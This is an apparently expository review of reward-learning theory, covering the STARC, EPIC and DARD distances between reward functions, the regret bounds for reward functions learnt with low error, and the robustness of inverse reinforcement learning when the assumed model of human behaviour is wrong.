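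A distance of 0.5 is harder to interpret. The halved distance equals sin(θ/2), where θ is the angle between the two standardised reward functions, so 0.5 usually means an angle of 60°. Two unrelated reward functions in a large environment are likely to be almost at right angles, which gives about 0.71, so a distance of 0.5 is closer than chance. Even so, optimising one function can lose all the reward available under the other. For example, with three actions, the rewards (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) are exactly 0.5 apart. The first two actions are equally good under the second function, so someone optimising it might choose the second action and get no reward under the first function. The distance is also 0.5 whenever exactly one of the two functions gives every policy the same value, because its standardised form is zero.

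The smallest-norm version is convenient for proofs but hard to compute in a large environment. For experiments, Skalse and colleagues prefer what they call value-adjusted levelling (VAL):

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where the average is over next states S′, and V(s) is the expected return from state s under some fixed policy, such as choosing actions at random. Here V acts as the potential function, and taking the average removes S′-redistribution. What remains is how much better action a is than the fixed policy's usual choice in that state. One can estimate it in any environment where one can run a policy and record what happens.

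### What the distance guarantees

The case for STARC rests on two bounds on regret, the true reward lost by following one policy when another was better. Suppose that R₁ is the true reward function and R₂ the learnt one, and that optimising R₂ moves an agent from policy π₁ to a policy π₂ that R₂ ranks at least as high. The upper bound is

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

The bracket is the gap between the best and worst attainable scores under the true reward, so the bound limits the loss as a share of everything at stake. The constant U depends on the environment and the version of STARC, but not on the reward functions. The lower bound states that for some such pair of policies, the loss is at least

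L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

for another positive constant L. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret.

The proof of the upper bound is fairly short. A policy's scores under the two standardised reward functions differ by at most a constant K times d. So if π₂ scores at least as high as π₁ under R₂, π₁ can outscore π₂ by at most 2Kd under standardised R₁. Undoing the standardisation multiplies this bound by the size of c(R₁), which in a finite environment is at most a constant times the range of J₁.

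The argument for the lower bound uses occupancy measures again. The occupancy vectors of all policies form a solid shape with flat faces, and each reward function has a direction in which scores rise fastest. If the directions for R₁ and R₂ differ, one can move within the shape so that the score under R₁ falls while the score under R₂ does not, and a wider angle between the directions allows a larger fall.

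The two bounds together make STARC unique up to a constant factor. Suppose d and d′ both satisfy them, and let w be the worst loss as a share of the range. Then Ld ≤ w ≤ U′d′, so d is at most U′/L times d′. By the same argument, d′ is at most a constant times d. Skalse and colleagues conclude that they have given "essentially a complete answer" to how to measure the distance between reward functions.

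This is a little too strong, because constant factors can matter a great deal. Two measures that are equivalent in this sense can still rank two learnt reward functions differently by their closeness to the truth. The size of U also determines how small a distance must be to give a useful guarantee. If U were 40, a distance above 0.025 would guarantee nothing, because the bound would exceed the largest possible loss.

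### EPIC and DARD

Adam Gleave, who is also a co-author of *STARC*, had proposed an earlier measure with other colleagues in 2020. It is called EPIC, for "equivalent-policy invariant comparison". EPIC also standardises both reward functions, using

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S, A and S′ are independent random draws from fixed distributions over states and actions. This removes potential shaping. The distance is then √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two standardised rewards across random transitions. EPIC deliberately makes no use of the environment's transition probabilities, so it cannot remove S′-redistribution.

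Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, and not taking it earns 0. One reward function assigns 1,001 and −999 to the two outcomes, and the other assigns 999 and −1,001. The action earns 1 on average under the first and −1 under the second, so the two functions rank the choices in opposite order and their STARC distance is 1. But their EPIC distance is tiny because the individual rewards are almost the same. Adding a large enough number to the first reward in each pair, and subtracting it from the second, brings the EPIC distance as close to 0 as one likes.

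Gleave and colleagues nevertheless proved a regret bound for EPIC, and Skalse and colleagues extend it from optimal policies to all pairs of policies. The bound is consistent with the example because it is proportional to the Euclidean norm of R₁ rather than to the range of attainable scores. In the example, the norm is about 1,400 and the range is only 1, so the bound can hold even when an agent loses the whole range. Skalse and colleagues argue that losses should be compared with what an agent could have gained or lost. This seems right, since rewards that cancel out on average make no difference.

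EPIC can also be large when it should be zero. Suppose one reward function is zero except for one action in one state, which earns 1 if it leads to state x and 0.1 if it leads to state y. A second function swaps the two amounts. The EPIC distance between them is positive, even though they rank policies identically under any transition probabilities. Both rank policies by how often they take that action, with earlier occurrences counting for more, or are indifferent if the action can lead to neither state.

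The *dynamics-aware reward distance* (DARD), which Blake Wulfe and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces some of EPIC's random states with states that the agent could reach. But it too removes only potential shaping, and it has no proven regret bound. It can also depend on rewards for impossible transitions. In an environment that cycles through three states whatever the agent does, every policy earns zero under any reward function that gives zero for all possible transitions. DARD can still assign two such reward functions a nonzero distance because they differ on impossible transitions.

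EPIC has the advantage that its regret bound holds with the same constant for every transition function, whereas a small STARC distance gives a guarantee for only one environment.

### The experiments

Skalse and colleagues tested how well 223 measures predict regret in randomly generated environments with 32 states, four actions and a discount rate of 0.95. Each measure combined a way of standardising reward functions, a way of normalising them and a way of measuring the distance between them. The test used 49,152 pairs of reward functions. When all three used the Euclidean norm, the correlation with regret was 0.856 for STARC using VAL, 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC. This STARC measure accounted for about 73% of the variation in regret, and EPIC for about 61%.

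The norms used to measure size and distance also mattered. Using absolute differences instead of squared ones raised STARC's correlation to 0.873, while one combination of norms lowered EPIC's to 0.052. Eight of the ten best measures used VAL, and the other two used a variant that removes only potential shaping. The variant did well only with norms that gave little weight to unlikely transitions, and this weighting may have much the same effect as removing S′-redistribution.

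These figures support STARC, but they don't quite support the theorems, because the experiment measured regret only between optimal policies and the bounds cover every pair of policies. Random rewards in random environments may also be unlike the errors a reward learning method makes.

A second experiment used Reacher, a simulated robot arm with continuous states and actions. Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance from the true reward function to four others. They did not halve the distances, so the maximum possible distance was 2.

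| Compared with the true reward | True distance | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Same reward with random potential shaping | 0 | 0.90 |
| Reward with a second, less valuable target | not known | 1.26 |
| Random reward | about 1.41 expected | 1.38 |
| Negative of the true reward | 2 | 1.71 |

The estimates are in the right order, but their values are inaccurate. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the first is too high because the calculation turns all noise into positive distance, but this doesn't explain why the last is too low. Independent noise in the two standardised rewards would explain both errors, because it makes any two functions look less related and so pulls every estimate towards 1.41. An estimate of 0.9 for two equivalent functions is no use in a regret bound, though it may still help to choose between candidates.

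### Limits and criticisms

The theorems assume finitely many states and actions, while Reacher's are continuous. One can still estimate the distance in such an environment, but the proofs do not cover that case.

STARC also depends on the transition function, which is often unknown. Skalse and colleagues don't consider this a serious limitation, because VAL needs only samples from the environment, and these can come from wherever the agent will eventually act. This solves the practical problem if that environment is available for testing. Otherwise, two reward functions can have a distance of 0 in the training environment and still lead to the large errors described earlier, in which a change in the transition probabilities reverses the optimal choice.

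The definition of regret is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. For example, the reward functions (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0.9, 0), defined over three actions, have a STARC distance of about 0.46, even though an agent that fully optimises either one takes the first action and so does equally well on both. The distance is large because an agent that falls short of the optimum can do much worse on the first function without doing worse on the second. An agent that takes the first action 90% of the time and the third action otherwise scores 0.9 on both. If it switches to always taking the second action, it still scores 0.9 on the second function but scores 0 on the first. Whether this matters depends on how close training gets to the optimum. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) uses a range of measures, the weakest of which depends only on how well the action that looks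 best under the learnt reward performs under the true one. The distance between these two functions on that measure is zero.

Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) argue in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* that requiring value functions is "somewhat contradictory", because computing them can take about as much computation as training policies, which comparing reward functions directly is meant to avoid. They describe the benefit as a marginally tighter correlation with regret. Their objection has some force in large environments, although evaluating one fixed policy is generally easier than finding the best one.

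Nyanhongo and colleagues focus on missing data. A 10 × 10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. EPIC includes rewards for the other transitions in its averages, and a dataset may not contain those rewards. Nyanhongo and colleagues propose a measure that handles such gaps better, and report that it groups reward functions from the same agent more reliably than EPIC and DARD do.

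Researchers still often use EPIC. For example, *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) trains rewards for robots by minimising their EPIC distance to a target, and cites STARC only as related work. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studies systems in which a language model writes a reward function, trains a policy on it and revises it. The paper cites EPIC distances as evidence that later revisions mainly adjust the weights of existing terms and seldom change the function's structure.

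All of these measures need the true reward function, or a stand-in for it, to judge a learnt one. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore recommends them for datasets that include the true rewards. When the true reward exists only in people's heads, researchers can use STARC in a theorem about a learning method but cannot compute it for a particular learnt reward.

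### Low error on the training data, high regret afterwards

Developers can usually measure a learnt reward function's average error on data like those used to train it. Lukas Fluri and colleagues, including Abate and Skalse, show in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) that a reward function with very low average error can still lead to a policy with high regret.

Suppose a chatbot can give an ordinary answer with a true reward of 1 or a harmful one with a true reward of 0. The training data come from a model that gives the harmful answer once in 1,000 times. A learnt reward function assigns 1 to the ordinary answer and 1.01 to the harmful one. Its average error on the data is only about 0.001, because the harmful answer is rare there, but the policy that maximises the learnt reward gives the harmful answer every time. The STARC distance between the two reward functions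 is 1.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy reward as one that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy. The two rewards may still differ by any amount where that policy rarely or never goes.

Low error guarantees low regret if it is low enough for the data in question. If the harmful answer makes up one part in 1,000 of the data and the average error is 0.0001, the error on that answer cannot exceed 0.1, so the ordinary answer still scores higher. More generally, Fluri and colleagues prove that when the data cover every possibility, for any limit on regret there is an error level low enough to keep regret below it. But for any error level fixed in advance, there are realistic data distributions for which it is not low enough.

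The guarantee is hard to use because the required error depends on the rarest possibility. With 32 states and four actions, there are 128 state-action combinations, so the rarest makes up less than 1% of the data at best. A language model has vastly more possible responses. Collecting the data more cleverly doesn't remove the problem, because if there are 1,000 distinct harmful answers, at least one must make up no more than a thousandth of the data.

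Developers who train chatbots with human feedback usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. With the standard penalty (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), the trained policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(a) · exp(R(a)/λ),

where π₀ is the original policy, R is the learnt reward and λ is the weight of the penalty. Fluri and colleagues find that this kind of regularisation does not remove the mismatch between error and regret.

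The same example shows why. If the learnt reward of the harmful answer is 10, the average error is 0.01, and with λ = 1 the trained model gives that answer about 89% of the time. Stronger regularisation, with λ = 3, reduces this to 2%. But suppose the harmful answer occurs only once in 10,000 times and its learnt reward is 100. The average error is still 0.01, yet the model gives the harmful answer almost every time, even with λ = 3. Capping the learnt reward would prevent this particular failure. Raising λ further would too, but it would also keep the model from improving much on the original.

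These results show what can happen, but not how often it does. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) provide some evidence on frequency from small simulated environments. They optimised proxy rewards at increasing strength, with proxies ranging from nearly identical to the true reward to unrelated. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell. Their explanation again uses the shape formed by the occupancy vectors. At first, a policy can improve by moving almost directly in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the angle between the two rewards is less than 90°. When the policy reaches a face of the shape, it has to turn, and the new direction may raise the proxy while lowering the true reward.

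This suggests a rule for when to stop. If the true reward's direction is within 20° of the proxy's (a halved STARC distance of about 0.17), any step within 70° of the proxy's direction is safe, because it is at most 90° from the true reward's direction. Karwowski and colleagues prove that stopping before the first unsafe step avoids any fall in the true reward, though the agent may miss later gains. To apply the rule, a developer needs an upper limit on the angle between the learnt reward and the true reward. Nobody can observe the true reward, and a low average error on the training data does not provide this limit.

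## When the assumed model of human behaviour is wrong

A learner can rank every policy correctly from a Boltzmann-rational person's behaviour, but only if it correctly assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational. Skalse and Abate chose IRL as their test case for wrong assumptions because it relies so heavily on a model of the person. They point out that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and psychology, while most IRL algorithms assume some form of noisy optimality. Researchers can improve models of human behaviour but will never perfect them, so it matters whether a mostly accurate model leads to a mostly accurate reward function.

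A wrong model of human behaviour matters less if the aim is only to imitate someone, since a false reward function can still produce good imitation. Skalse and Abate are mainly concerned with using IRL to find out what a person wants.

An example from Skalse and Abate's work on discounting illustrates the problem. Joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefits afterwards have a reward of 30. Suppose a person discounts hyperbolically, so that a reward t steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + t). Before joining, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person joins. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home. With these rewards, nobody with a constant discount rate would join and then leave. A learner that assumes a constant rate would therefore have to infer that the person finds joining the gym, or going home from it,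 rewarding in itself.

### Defining robustness

In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate extend the framework for partial identifiability to a learner that assumes a person follows model f when they actually follow a different model, g. The learner infers a reward function R′ for which f(R′) = g(R*), where R* is the true reward function. The model f is robust to g if, for every R*, every such R′ is acceptable. "Acceptable" can mean that R′ has the same optimal policies as R* or, more strictly, that it ranks all policies the same way.

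The definition has two other substantive conditions. Model f must give acceptable results when it is true, because otherwise it might succeed on data from g only by luck. It must also be able to explain any policy that g produces, since it is unclear what a learner would do with data that are impossible under its model.

Most of the results rely on one lemma. If the assumed model f gives acceptable results when it is true, it is robust to the true model g exactly when, for every reward function, the person behaves as f predicts for some acceptable substitute. One can therefore find which errors f tolerates by listing the acceptable substitutes and working out what f predicts for each.

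### What the standard models tolerate

Potential shaping and S′-redistribution don't affect a Boltzmann-rational policy, so the only order-preserving changes to the rewards that alter the model's predictions are those that rescale them. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as doubling the reliability parameter β. The learner is therefore guaranteed to recover the full ordering if its only mistake is the value of β, but not if it makes any other mistake about the model.

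It recovers the right optimal policies under the much weaker condition that the person's most likely actions in each state are exactly the optimal ones. Someone who takes a random action 5% of the time, whatever the stakes, and otherwise acts optimally meets this condition. Strictly, the theorem also requires the person to take every action at least occasionally, but Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to work even if the person never takes some actions.

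A learner can meet one standard but not the other when a person is more careful in some situations than in others. Suppose a person faces one of two situations with equal probability. The right action gains 1 in the first and 0.8 in the second, but the person is more careful in the second, with β = 2 instead of β = 1. They choose correctly 73% of the time in the first situation and 83% in the second. A learner that assumes β = 1 throughout infers gains of 1 and 1.6. It still identifies the best action in each situation, but it wrongly ranks a policy that is right only in the second situation above one that is right only in the first.

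The maximal causal entropy (MCE) model also recovers the ordering only if the only error is in α, the weight on the bonus for randomness. It is not interchangeable with the Boltzmann-rational model, even though each leaves the same things undetermined when it correctly describes the demonstrator. Suppose one road leads to a single good option, worth 1, and two disastrous ones, while another leads to three options worth 0.6 each. With γ = 0.9 and α = 1, an MCE demonstrator takes the second road about 65% of the time, because it gets a bonus for choosing randomly among the three options. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality wrongly concludes that the second road is better.

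The optimality model tolerates no error. It predicts the same behaviour for any two reward functions with the same optimal policies, so if the person behaves differently from its prediction, the learner must infer the wrong optimal policies. For example, if someone sometimes takes a slightly inferior action, the learner treats that action as just as good as the best one.

A wrong model of behaviour can still fit the data well. Any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability is Boltzmann-rational for some reward function, so the Boltzmann-rational model can fit a person's behaviour perfectly in one environment and still be false. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) acknowledges that the inferred reward function is still well defined then, but need not be the person's own. Data from several environments could expose the error, because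 a single reward function would have to explain the person's behaviour in all of them.

The longer 2024 paper by Skalse and Abate gives some reasons to doubt that a better model of people would tolerate more error. Suppose a model is continuous, meaning that small changes in reward produce small changes in behaviour, and that multiplying all rewards by a positive constant never changes its predictions. Any reward function can then be shrunk towards zero without changing the policy, so by continuity every reward function must produce the same policy as zero reward. A continuous model whose predictions depend on the reward at all must therefore respond to the scale of rewards, for at least some reward functions. This makes it natural for such a model to tolerate errors about scale, as the Boltzmann-rational and MCE models do.

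Skalse and Abate give only an informal argument that a behavioural model has little room for harmless mistakes if it can produce every policy and always reveals the policy ordering. With ten states and four actions, a policy has 30 free probabilities, while the possible policy orderings form a 29-dimensional space. That leaves roughly one dimension for harmless mistakes.

### Small mistakes about discounting and the environment

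The 2023 results implied that a learner with the wrong discount rate or transition function may infer the wrong optimal policies. But the results rest on a yes-or-no standard that counts even a tiny error as a failure. Skalse and Abate wrote that if the assumed values were nearly right, the learnt policy ordering would "presumably" be similar to the true one, and left the question for later.

In 2024 Skalse and Abate returned to this problem using the STARC distance. They call a model ε-robust if the learnt reward function is always within ε of the true one. The lemma carries over to the Boltzmann-rational and MCE models, which are ε-robust only if the person always behaves as the model predicts for some reward function within ε of the true one. This characterises every tolerable error, but Skalse and Abate admit that the condition is hard to interpret, so they also study particular kinds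 of error.

Skalse and colleagues found that a small error in the assumed discount rate does not guarantee a small error in the inferred reward function. If a behavioural model's predictions are unaffected by potential shaping, any error in the discount rate, however small, rules out a guarantee that the inferred reward function is within a distance of 0.5 of the true one. This applies to all three standard models in any environment where actions affect what happens next. At a distance of 0.5, optimising one reward function can lose everything available under the other. The theorem matters in practice because estimates of how people discount vary fairly widely.

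Their example has three states. From s₀, a person can go straight to s₂ or take a detour through s₁. Suppose a learner that assumes γ = 0.9 infers that the direct route pays 0.8, while the detour pays 0 on the first step and 1 on the second. The detour is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so it is better. Now add 0.9x to the reward for the first step of the detour and subtract x from the second. At γ = 0.9 the detour is worth

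0.9x + 0.9(1 − x) = 0.9

for every x, so the data cannot determine x. But if the person's discount rate is really 0.91, the detour is worth

0.9x + 0.91(1 − x) = 0.91 − 0.01x.

When x is greater than 11, this is less than 0.8. The direct route is then optimal under the learnt reward function at the person's own discount rate, although the person usually takes the detour.

The 0.5 comes from the triangle inequality. In the worst case, two reward functions that fit the same data rank policies in opposite orders, which puts them a distance of 1 apart. Any third function is then at least 0.5 from one of them.

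The reversal in the example happens only if someone uses the learnt function with a different discount rate from the one the learner assumed. A developer who kept using 0.9 would find the detour best for every x. More generally, if a Boltzmann-rational learner has the wrong discount rate or transition function, planning with the same wrong values makes the person's most likely actions optimal, so the errors cancel. But in that case the developer could have found the same policy by copying those actions, without learning a reward function.

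This cancellation is less likely when the mistake is about the environment, because an agent trained in the real world experiences the true transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate prove that if a model's predictions are unaffected by S′-redistribution, any error in the transition function, even for one action in one state, makes it impossible to guarantee that the learned reward is at a distance below 0.5 from the true one. In the slippery grid described earlier, two people whose reward functions disagree about left and right on a normal floor can behave identically on a slippery one. If the learner wrongly assumes that the floor is normal, it receives the same data from both people, so it must be badly wrong about at least one of them. The same can happen if the floor is normal but the people believe it is slippery.

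In a third theorem, Skalse and Abate prove that for any continuous model, an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy, whatever its cause, can move the learnt reward function by almost the maximum distance. Small changes are unavoidable because a learner has to estimate the policy from a limited number of actions. Suppose two actions have rewards of 0.01 and 0. With β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational person chooses the first action 50.25% of the time. If the rewards are swapped, the figure is 49.75%. The two policies are almost the same, but the reward functions rank all policies in opposite orders.

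Setting a minimum size for the reward function doesn't exclude these near-indifferent cases, even if they are rare, because potential shaping can make any reward function large. Adding 100 to both rewards gives 100.01 and 100 in one case, and 100 and 100.01 in the other, and the person behaves exactly as before.

### How much weight the worst case deserves

The counterexamples can require implausible rewards. With x = 11, the detour's steps have rewards of 9.9 and −10, although the original rewards were between 0 and 1. A smaller error in the discount rate requires even larger rewards. If the true rate is 0.901, the preference doesn't flip until x exceeds 101. If rewards were known to lie between −2 and 2, x could be at most about 2.2, and at a rate of 0.91 the detour would still be worth about 0.89.

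Skalse and Abate respond to this kind of objection by arguing that every reward function has a misleading counterpart that fits the data equally well, so it isn't enough to assume that the true reward function is an ordinary one. A learner that prefers simple or moderate candidates doesn't avoid the problem either, because any rule it uses to choose between the candidates will select the same one regardless of which is true.

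Neither reply works if the true reward function and the learner's choice both come from the same restricted set. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the rewards can help, for example to those that depend only on the state and action, but they note that someone has to make sure the true reward function is in the set. Some restrictions also solve the problem by making it trivial. If only one transition has a nonzero reward, the discount rate doesn't affect which policies are optimal, so a wrong discount rate does no harm to the choice of optimal policy. On any restricted set, a Boltzmann-rational learner with the wrong transition function recovers the exact ordering only if, for each reward function in the set, the error has the same effect as a change in β. Skalse and Abate conclude that the overall picture is "mostly unchanged".

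That conclusion is too pessimistic if the aim is a small distance rather than an exact match. Suppose that all rewards are below some limit and that the person is not close to indifferent between all policies, in the sense that the standardised reward function has some minimum size before scaling. For the Boltzmann-rational and MCE models, a small enough error in the discount rate or transition function then guarantees a small STARC distance, measured at the true values. If the distance stayed large as the error shrank to zero, in the limit two reward functions with different orderings would produce the same policy under the correct model, which the earlier identifiability theorem rules out. So the 2023 presumption is right under these conditions. The argument doesn't establish how small the error must be, and the required error could be impractically small if the limits are loose.

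A probabilistic version also holds. If the true reward function belongs to some set with 95% probability, the learner chooses a reward function from that set whenever it can, and the model is robust on the set, the result is acceptable with at least 95% probability. Skalse and Abate suggest sets of simple or sparse reward functions but do not work out which errors are tolerable on those sets.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* contains a positive result of roughly this kind. The result assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with a known limit on the size of the weights. If the expert departs from the assumed model, for example because the learner assumes the wrong amount of randomness, the guarantees about new environments still hold, with an extra error proportional to the expert's suboptimality. The guarantees cover only the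 policy that is best under the learnt reward, which is a weaker standard than the STARC distance. The result also doesn't address mistakes about the discount rate, because the setting has a fixed number of steps and no discounting.

### Other studies, and attempts at more robust learning

Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan studied the same general question in 2022, in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. Skalse and Abate object that the paper measures error by Euclidean distance, which is a poor guide to how reward functions rank policies, and that it assumes a single reward function fits the data best. They also object that many of its results rely on strong log-concavity, and that Hong and colleagues don't say whether this usually holds. The condition means, roughly, that the fit gets worse at some minimum rate as one moves away from the best reward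 function.

These assumptions exclude potential shaping and S′-redistribution, which don't change the fit, and so exclude the candidates that the theorems on discounting and transitions rely on. The two sets of results therefore contradict each other less than they may seem to. The assumptions are false if any reward function is possible, but they could be reasonable when the reward depends on a few known features.

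The experimental results are somewhat more hopeful than the theorems. In 2021 Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Dragan tested IRL with many models of human irrationality from behavioural psychology. According to Skalse and Abate, the tests confirmed that a wrong model can cause large errors, but also showed that making the model more accurate reduces them. This is compatible with the theorems, which show only that a more accurate model is not guaranteed to reduce the errors.

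*Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) describes an observer who is wrong about how uncertain a demonstrator initially was about one of four options. The demonstrator is still learning which option is best. The observer's errors were largest early on and generally shrank over 2,000 rounds, because the demonstrator's initial beliefs mattered less as it gained experience. More data would not correct a wrong discount rate in the same way, since Skalse and Abate's theorems already assume unlimited data.

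A learner can also be wrong about which options the person had. If someone took the bus because no taxi was available, a learner that thinks they could have taken a taxi may infer that they prefer buses. Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Dragan studied such mistakes in 2020 and, as Skalse and Abate report, showed that they are sometimes catastrophic. Luca Viano and colleagues proposed an algorithm in 2021 that reduces the harm from a wrong transition function, and Skalse and Abate call for more such methods.

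Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that one cannot reliably learn the behavioural model from data, instead of assuming it, by looking for the simplest combination of model and reward function that fits the behaviour. Some degenerate explanations always remain. For example, someone who perfectly maximises a reward function behaves exactly like someone who perfectly minimises its negative, and the second explanation is hardly more complicated.

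Escaping this result requires information beyond the behaviour itself. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on tasks whose reward functions are already known, and training a system to predict rewards directly from behaviour. This removes the need to specify a behavioural model, but it works only if people behave in much the same way on the tasks that matter as on the training tasks. It also cannot distinguish between reward functions that produce identical behaviour, so the ambiguity behind the theorems on discounting and transitions remains. The system's choice between such functions depends on which rewards were common in its training tasks.
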